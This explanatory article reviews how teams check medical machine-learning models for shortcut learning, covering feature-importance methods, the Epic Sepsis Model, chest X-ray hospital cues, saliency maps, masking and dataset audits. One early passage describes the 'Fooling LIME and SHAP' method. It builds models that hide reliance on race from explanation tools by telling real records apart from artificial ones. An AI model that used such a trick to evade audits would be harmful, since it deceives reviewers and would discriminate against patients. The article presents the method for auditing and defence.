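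When rankings disagree like this, at least one of them doesn't describe what the team thinks it does, but the disagreement doesn't show which. For eye disease, LIME's ranking is suspect because its simple models described the forest poorly, reaching the same yes-or-no answer for only 54% of patients. Agreement is weak evidence too, because SHAP and permutation importance can both go wrong on the same impossible patients. Global rankings may also agree better than local ones. Qureshi and colleagues found that permutation importance and averaged SHAP values put broadly similar features at the top.

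LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, some of which describe impossible patients, and a dishonest developer could exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using data on crime and credit. They built models that relied on a sensitive feature, such as race, when a record looked real and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature, although the models discriminated against real people.

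A hospital therefore can't accept a vendor's SHAP plot as proof that a model is free of a shortcut. The experiment does not suggest that ordinary training produces such models, since the researchers built the switch on purpose. The switch also doesn't defeat every test, because a real record with a single entry changed, if it remains plausible, is much harder for the model to distinguish from an ordinary one.

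### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

Even a perfect measurement describes only one model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on something else. Suppose the outcome now depends equally on the two blood pressures, as *x*₁ + *x*₂ plus random noise, and a model using both explains 50% of the variation. The model 1.9*x*₁ uses only systolic pressure and the model 1.9*x*₂ uses only mean pressure, yet each explains 47.5%. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either of these two, but if a hospital's monitors begin to record mean pressure wrongly, only the second will fail.

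In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) propose taking all the models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best, and finding the lowest and highest permutation importance that any of them gives to a feature. They call this range model class reliance. Among linear models that are at least as accurate as the two single-pressure models, the importance of systolic pressure ranges from 0 to about 7.4, so the data don't determine how much a good model should rely on it.

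The range is useful when a model relies on a shortcut. If the lowest value is near zero, some other model is nearly as accurate without the shortcut, and the team can look for it. If even the lowest value is high, every accurate model of that type relies on the shortcut, and removing it will reduce accuracy on the available data.

The same training procedure can also produce different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks differed only in technical details such as their random starting values, and performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day and the selection of laboratory tests in the records, the networks' results differed more. Some networks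 depended more than others on how the hospital worked. A team should therefore repeat its check after each retraining, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one good model relies more on systolic pressure and an equally good one relies more on mean pressure. A complete ranking puts one of the two first. A stable ranking gives the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. A team can report the two pressures as tied, or accept that its ranking describes only one model and may change after retraining.

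### Retraining without the feature

One stronger test is to delete the feature, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. This avoids impossible patients, because every record is real apart from the missing column. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, it corrected the inflated importance of the two correlated features.

However, retraining measures whether other features can replace this one, not whether the existing model uses it. In the worked example, where the model is 2*x*₁, shuffling systolic pressure raises the average squared error by 8. If the team deletes systolic pressure and retrains, the error rises by only 0.76, because the new model can use mean pressure instead. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) warn in *Feature Importance* that a feature's importance under this test shrinks toward zero as its correlation with the others grows. If ten columns were exact copies of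 one another, deleting any one would not raise the error, however much the model depended on the group. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend deleting correlated features together.

If removing a suspected shortcut hardly lowers accuracy, the team can leave it out. It should still check whether the same information can be inferred from the remaining features, as it could for the breathing tube in the Boston intensive care data. A large drop in accuracy does not show that the feature is legitimate, because removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy on any test data that contain it.

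The team can also train a model on the suspect feature alone. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this model's improvement over a constant prediction the feature's marginal importance. If the hour of a blood test predicts death almost as well as the full model, the full model's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned anything about the disease.

### Changing the feature while keeping the patient plausible

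To test the existing model, a team can limit changes in a feature to values that are plausible given the rest of the patient's record. One way is to predict the feature from all the other features and shuffle only the prediction errors between patients. A patient with a high systolic pressure then receives a new mean pressure that is also fairly high. In the worked example, shuffling systolic pressure this way raises the squared error by 1.52 instead of 8. The smaller figure measures only what systolic pressure adds to the information in mean pressure.

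Borgonovo and colleagues found that this procedure can still produce values outside the possible range. They improved it by converting each feature to a normal distribution first and then converting it back. For one feature in the Boston house-price model, importance fell from about 220 to 0.72 once the procedure stopped generating houses with impossible values. They proved that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones, but only if the correlations between features have a particular simple form. Patient records often won't meet this condition because they contain yes-or-no entries and missing values.

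A team can use accumulated local effects to check the direction and shape of a feature's effect on the prediction. This method divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, changes each patient's value only from one end of its interval to the other, so that the altered records stay close to real ones, and adds up the average changes in the prediction. The resulting curves are suitable for checking expectations about shape, but when Borgonovo and colleagues turned them into importance scores, the ranking was wrong for the correlated features.

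Some entries have to change together. If a team raises a patient's weight without updating the body mass index, the record becomes inconsistent. Clinicians can list which entries depend on one another.

### Scoring the model before clinicians acted: the Epic Sepsis Model

None of these tests shows whether a model's predictions give clinicians new information. A model that runs throughout a hospital stay may look accurate because it relies on the antibiotics and blood tests that doctors order once they suspect the disease. A team can check for this by scoring only the predictions made before clinicians acted on their suspicion.

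The best-known example is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital software company Epic. The model was a form of logistic regression, so its weights would have been as easy to read as those of the pneumonia model if Epic had published them. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 in an independent test, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It also compares the model's alerts with what clinicians were already doing. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

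In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. When they counted all the predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. But clinicians often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the criteria, so the researchers then left out every prediction made after the first sign of a treatment plan, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

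At this hospital, the model could not identify patients with sepsis before their clinicians had begun to act. This result alone does not prove that the model relied on the clinicians' orders, because patients also become sicker with time, which would make later predictions easier even for a model that used only vital signs. To tell these explanations apart, a team could remove the orders from the records, keep the vital signs and run the model again. The team would also have to observe patients with and without sepsis for comparable periods, because if it uses each patient's highest score, patients observed for longer have more chances of a high one.

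Epic has since replaced this version. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that it had overhauled the model to depend less on antibiotic orders and to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures don't measure how well the new version works. Local training can also change what a model relies on, so each hospital would need to repeat the test on its own version.

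### Comparing a ranking with the literature

Many teams do much less. They produce a global ranking, look up the top features in medical journals and report that the model makes clinical sense. Qureshi and colleagues ran a check of this kind in their 2026 study, comparing the most important features for each of the four datasets with published risk factors. No clinician reviewed the lists. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as face validity only, not clinical validation. Their main aim was to compare explanation methods.

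The models had little chance of failing the check, because nobody had stated in advance which features would count against them. For cesarean sections, the top features included a previous cesarean, which any obstetrician would expect. They also included domestic violence, the type of household toilet, and whether the mother read a newspaper or magazine. Qureshi and colleagues interpret domestic violence and household conditions as signs of wider social and economic risks. That may be right, but one could find a similar explanation for almost any feature in a household survey.

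Their own results show how weak the check is, since a model can evidently use the right features and still predict poorly. One of the models, a neural network for tables called TabNet, was right for only 40% of patients in the early diabetes data and 43% in the breast cancer data, which is less accurate than a coin toss. Yet its most important features agreed with the literature on both diseases. For diabetes they included excessive urination and sudden weight loss, and for breast cancer they described the shape and texture of the tumor.

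A ranking also does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. If the Pittsburgh team had ranked the features of its neural network and found asthma near the top, the ranking would have been consistent with the literature, because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. It would not have shown that asthma made the network more likely to recommend sending a patient home.

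## Images: finding out which part of the picture the model uses

A chest X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, consists of 50,176 numbers, none with a fixed clinical meaning. A column in a patient record always holds the same measurement, such as blood urea nitrogen, but the same pixel in an X-ray may show lung in one patient, a rib in another and a pacemaker in a third. A team therefore can't measure global reliance by averaging a pixel's importance across patients, and it can't write a clinical expectation about a pixel.

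A reviewer has to group pixels into regions, such as the lungs or the image corners, or into concepts, such as a chest tube or the make of the scanner. The team can then state an expectation, for example that covering everything outside the chest must not change the predicted risk of pneumonia. Agniel and colleagues could compare a blood test's result with its timing because the records stored the two separately. In an X-ray, signs of disease and traces of the care process share the same pixels, so nobody can simply delete the part that reveals which scanner was used.

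### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks trained at some hospitals work at others. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. Its labels were also looser, counting reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

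A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score can exceed both because the AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of these pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gets all of these right and half of the 25% in which both images come from the same hospital, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test images.

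They then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

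The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on the Indiana images. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is much clearer in every row except the balanced one.

A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It was helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average. Training at a single hospital would not have fully solved the problem either. A network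 correctly sorted all 6,254 portable scans in a test set by whether they came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterward that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored one department's images with inverted colors.

### Hip fractures after matching

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) directly tested how much of a model's accuracy depended on such information. They trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system and tested them on another 5,970, of which 207 showed a fracture. From the images, the models predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78, as well as 19 other variables, including the scanner model (1.00) and whether the doctor had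 marked the order as a priority (0.79).

They then kept the 207 fracture images and changed which images without a fracture they compared them with. For each fracture, they looked for a fracture-free image from a similar patient, and later from a similar patient who had received similar care:

| Images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
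| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these plus scanner, department, order priority and other care-process features | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Its apparent ability to detect fractures had come from what the image revealed about the type of patient and care, which a team would have missed if it had balanced only age and sex.

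This was a simple model, so its failure is weak evidence about stronger ones. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarized the result in ten numbers. Their training data contained only 572 images with fractures. When they repeated the matching with another group's Australian model, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. That model cropped each image to the hip joint, kept it at a much higher resolution, and was trained on more fractures.

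Hidden reliance on patient information also matters when the information is medically relevant. A radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen will consider this alongside the model's score, and will count the fall twice if the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

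### COVID-19, beer and refried beans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in 2021). The 408 positive images came from an online collection gathered largely from figures in scientific publications, and the 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore perfectly separated the positive images from the negative ones.

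The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected models trained on a second dataset, in which both the positive and the negative images came from the Valencia region, to do better, but these also performed much worse on images from outside their own dataset. They ruled out some other explanations by showing that the gap remained with simpler networks and in a stricter test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

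In a more absurd example, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans (*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*). *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a news release from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, calls the accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, calls it moderate and argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with real understanding.

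X-rays carry traces of the equipment and the clinic, and probably of the patient's age and sex, all of which can correlate with diet. A model can therefore predict something from an image that contains no direct sign of it, and a researcher who reports a "new sign" of disease because a model predicts it well may have found only a difference between clinics. Hill also reports that when the researchers stopped a network from learning one such cue, it learned another that it had not used before. A team that removes one cue therefore has to repeat its whole check on the new model.

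Researchers call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers, analyzed 37 in detail, and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcut learning. Their review set out to collect methods, so this conclusion is better read as an informed judgment than as a measured rate.

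### Saliency maps

The quickest test is to draw a saliency map. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. DeGrave and colleagues used a more elaborate version, Expected Gradients, which gives pixel *i* of image *x* the value

φᵢ(*x*) = E[ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ]

where *f* is the model and *x*′ is a comparison image, in this case a training image without COVID-19. The number α runs from 0 to 1, so the method blends gradually from the comparison image to the patient's image and tracks the model's sensitivity to the pixel along the way. E is the average over many comparison images and blends. With a single comparison image, this is Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

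The maps for the COVID-19 models sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19. The researchers therefore had reason to test whether the models relied on these features.

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test for this. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its learning should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a common method that produces coarse heat maps, did change. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely did, because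 they mostly traced the edges in the picture. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. A team with access to its model's weights can run the first test in minutes. Passing shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right places.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared the maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven matched the outlines significantly worse than a second set of human outlines did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

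A poor match can mean either that the map badly describes a model that relies on the abnormality or that it accurately describes a model that relies on something else. Because the comparison cannot distinguish these cases, it is more useful for judging whether a map can point a clinician to the disease than for finding out what a model relies on.

A good match can also mislead, because a map shows where the model is sensitive but not which property of that place matters. Each map also explains only one image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used SHAP on chest X-rays and found that a pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart. People can recognize a pacemaker on a map, but as Sourget and colleagues point out, a faint noise pattern that a scanner spreads over the whole image may not show up. Clinicians may also fail to act on an obvious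 warning, as often happened in the Michigan trial when they saw maps that highlighted bone.

### Covering part of the image

Masking tests the model's behavior more directly. The team blacks out a region of the image and measures how much accuracy changes. If a model relies on the lungs to find lung disease, covering the lungs should sharply reduce its accuracy, and covering everything else should reduce it only slightly.

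Sourget and colleagues tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with five conditions to detect, including effusion, a collection of fluid around the lungs. A network trained on whole images detected effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out, but only 0.47, about the level of guessing, when everything except the lungs was. New networks trained on images with the whole rectangle enclosing the lungs blacked out still reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at a sample of the images without lungs and found only two of the 35 conditions present. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which remained visible because the mask covered only the lungs.

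Some of these numbers look worse for the model than they should. Fluid from an effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the lung's outline can leave the fluid in the "no lungs" image and cut it out of the "only lungs" one. Keeping a rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline raised the first network's AUC from 0.47 to 0.91. An X-ray with a large blacked-out area is also unlike anything in the training data, the same objection Hooker and Mentch raised against shuffled patient records. A team can partly address this by also masking random regions of the same size.

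The results from networks trained on images without lungs avoid both objections. They show that the rest of the picture contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, but not that a model trained on whole images uses it. Together, the two sets of results are strong evidence that the images contained predictive information other than signs of disease and that the original network relied on at least some of it.

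A second experiment used 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and the disc was also more useful to the networks than the rest of the image. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those given everything except the disc. But doctors judge how large the pale cup inside the disc is relative to the disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for only one group of patients, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0. The model was therefore sensitive to the size of the visible area, so it may have relied on the size of the disc instead of the relative size of the cup. Neither masking the disc nor drawing a saliency map would have revealed this.

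Withholding the image altogether is the extreme form of masking, and it has exposed language models that answer questions about scans they never received.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

A team can learn more by changing a single feature while keeping the image realistic. DeGrave and colleagues did this to test what they suspected from their saliency maps. They took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the patches that contained the left or right marker. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one.

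Any crude edit to an image might change a network's output, so a control test replaced the marker swap with swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply. These tests show that the models responded to the markers and to the position of the shoulders, but they used too few images to show how much of the models' overall accuracy came from these features.

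To swap patches, a reviewer must already suspect a particular feature. Reviewers can use generative models, which produce realistic artificial images, to find features nobody has thought of. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back again. The networks also had to return an image to its original state after converting it both ways, so that they would make no more changes than necessary. The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers, annotations and brightness at the edges.

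These networks learned from the X-rays rather than from the COVID-19 models, so their changes show how the two sets of images differ, but not necessarily which differences the models use. The researchers therefore ran the converted images through the COVID-19 models, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The changes thus included most of what the models relied on, but this test does not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

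A later study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), examines five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. For each photograph, a generative network produced slightly altered versions that changed the model's prediction. Dermatologists then put the differences into words. The models relied on the pattern of pigment in the spot, as dermatologists do, and also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph.

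The doctors can name only changes they can see, and the generator may alter several things at once. For example, it might change both dark pigment and a certain color balance if the two usually occurred together in its training images. *RoentMod*, a 2026 model that edits chest X-rays, uses the same approach to find and correct shortcuts. Before trusting such an edit, a radiologist should confirm that it changed only the intended feature.

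### Balanced and external test data

All the tests so far use altered images. A team can instead use unaltered images from test patients chosen so that the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis, as Badgeley and colleagues did with their matched patients. This avoids unrealistic images and measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the shortcut, so it is the strongest test for any shortcut that the hospital has recorded.

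In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) varied the shortcut's strength in small steps. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The researchers used two devices of the same model to image the calves of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. Even after extensive correction for known differences between the devices, a network could identify the device perfectly, and almost perfectly (AUC 0.98) from a square of tissue 3 mm wide. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77.

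They then selected training patients so that disease and device were unrelated, weakly related or strongly related. They measured the relation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 or −1 when one device has scanned all the ill people and the other all the healthy people. Models trained on data with a coefficient of −0.5 did well on test data with the same coefficient and got steadily worse as the relation in the test data weakened or reversed. Bias was already evident at 0.25. If both devices scan equally many people and half of all the people are ill, that corresponds to 62.5% of people being ill on one device and 37.5% on the other, a difference that could easily arise between two clinics. Models trained on balanced data worked about equally well on both devices.

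Saliency maps would have given some warning here. When the maps were averaged over a balanced set of test images, the area they highlighted moved from the middle of the tissue toward the area above the skin as the relation grew stronger. The two machines were different versions of the same device model, so the study does not show that identical machines would differ as much.

Testing at another hospital is easier to arrange than balancing because it doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. But a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model used a shortcut. When Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on American images, the networks trained on images with the lungs removed did little better than guessing, as expected if they had learned local peculiarities, but those trained only on the lungs did about as badly.

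A model that stays accurate at new hospitals may still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model that relied on either could keep part of its accuracy there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube might pass a test at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. To find this fault, a team has to test the model on patients without tubes.

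### Information a model has but doesn't use

A network can encode which hospital an X-ray came from without using that information in its predictions. Suppose a pneumonia model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *h*₁ for the cloudiness of the lungs and *h*₂ for the type of scanner, and its score is 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂. The value of *h*₂ identifies the scanner type perfectly, but changing it would never change a prediction.

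To measure encoding, researchers usually remove a network's final layer, freeze the rest, and train a new final layer to predict the attribute they suspect. Success shows that the network retains information about the attribute, which is easy to confuse with using it to make predictions. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" as a known example, apparently referring to the study by Badgeley and colleagues. That study predicted the scanner from the image with perfect accuracy.

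The distinction matters most for race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Clinical experts often cannot do this from the same images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with 0.61, so neither explains the networks' performance. The networks still succeeded on cropped and degraded images, so a hospital has no simple way to remove the information. A diagnostic model could therefore use race, and people reviewing its images would be unlikely to notice, though the study does not show that any particular model does this.

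Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for use in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. For a model that diagnoses a disease and might rely on age, it works as follows:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share most of their layers.
2. Repeat the training many times, each time turning the influence of the age output on the shared layers up or down. Some versions then encode age strongly and others hardly at all.
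3. For each version, freeze the shared layers and measure how well a new final layer can predict age from them.
4. Measure how much the disease predictions' error rates differ between younger and older patients.
5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4 across all the versions.

If versions of the model that encode age more strongly also treat age groups more unequally, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the two are unrelated, the inequality has another cause, such as poorer images of older patients. Brown and colleagues found cases where the two were unrelated, so removing information about age would not have made the model fairer. The test is useful for attributes such as age that are also risk factors, because some reliance on them is legitimate and finding them encoded in the network doesn't show that the model uses them as a shortcut. But the test requires retraining the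 model many times, so a hospital cannot run it on a product it has bought.

Bender and colleagues' balanced models show that a model can encode information without using it much. Their early layers still carried clear information about the device, yet their predictions hardly differed between devices.

### Shortcuts in foundation models

Information that a network encodes but doesn't use can become a problem if other developers build on that network. A foundation model is a large network trained once on a huge collection of images. Developers then adapt it to many tasks, often by training only a small final layer. If the network encodes which hospital an image came from, each new final layer can learn to use that information. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in one foundation model can therefore spread to many clinical products.

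In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models that analyze microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded the medical center that had supplied the image, which can be detectable because laboratories stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. The researchers calculated an index that exceeds 1 when biological features, such as the type of cancer, outweigh the center. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. When a classifier built on these models named the wrong type of cancer, it tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same center.

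Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that one foundation model for chest X-rays led to uneven performance across sex and race. Photoacoustic imaging has no comparable foundation model yet, but Knopp, Bender and colleagues had already identified sex as a shortcut in that field in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025). In the newer study, the device left a stronger trace in the images than sex did. A team that adapts a foundation model should therefore test the finished product on its own task, because neither the original developer's checks nor a check of another product built on the same model can show which features the new final layer uses.

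### Auditing the images before training

A model can learn a shortcut from an image only if some attribute predicts the label and leaves a trace in the image. Researchers can measure both before training a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which covered only images, to text and tables.

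The tool calls the first quantity utility. It is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and H(*Y* | *A*) is what remains of it once the attribute is known. The second quantity, detectability, is the mutual information between the attribute and a network's guess at it from the image alone. If the disease shapes the image, as a tumor does, the network might guess the attribute by first recognizing the disease. The tool therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and the benign images, so that differences between the two groups can't help.

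Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes were the year and the size of the original image, which few people would think to check. The networks could infer the original size even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Size probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, explained how this can happen in a Jerusalem Post article, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If a cancer clinic and a general skin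 clinic supply the images, they may use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler. A model can learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer, and then fail on a smartphone photograph.

The researchers tested how much accuracy a model could lose when a utility is as small as 0.05. They added an artificial mark to the images, setting how closely it matched the diagnosis, then trained a model and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. For marks about as informative as the year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a pattern seldom reverses completely in real hospitals.

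The audit can examine only recorded attributes, so it would miss the rulers unless the dataset listed them. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of cancer, because a genuine sign would also score highly on both measures, so clinicians still have to make that judgment. A low score for skin color means that skin color did not help to predict cancer in this collection, but a model trained on these images may still work less well on some skin colors.

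Another approach tests the images themselves for specific faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, including the Spanish collection BIMCV. However, DeGrave and colleagues had taken their second set of positive images from a BIMCV collection, and their models still learned shortcuts when the negative images came from a different source. A dataset without sharpness or contrast shortcuts may therefore still contain others, and a team has to repeat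 the audit whenever it combines datasets.

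## Clinical text and general-purpose language models

A surgeon's note from the day of an operation might read "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled." That sentence almost reveals the outcome to a model that predicts which patients will leave the next day. Filtering by time stamp would not remove it, because the surgeon wrote it before the prediction was made, so a team has to examine the words themselves.

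### Words that give away the discharge

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) checked which features a model relied on, using notes from 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic hospital. Patients went home the day after 438 of these operations. The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on medical text, to predict next-day discharge from the notes. They then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the note's tokens (words or parts of words). On average across the training notes, tokens such as "discharge" and "dc" were among the strongest contributors, even though the researchers had filtered the notes by time.

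Next they masked every token that ranked near the top and also appeared on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand. In the sentence about pain control, a blank replaced "tomorrow". Finally, they trained the same kind of model again on the masked notes and tested both models on notes they had left unchanged:

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
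| Next-day discharges the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. It improved even though the model ranked patients slightly less well, so the predicted probabilities had become closer to how often the outcome occurred. Cho and colleagues give no margins of error. They also did not mask random words for comparison, so the improvement might come from masking in general rather than from removing these particular words.

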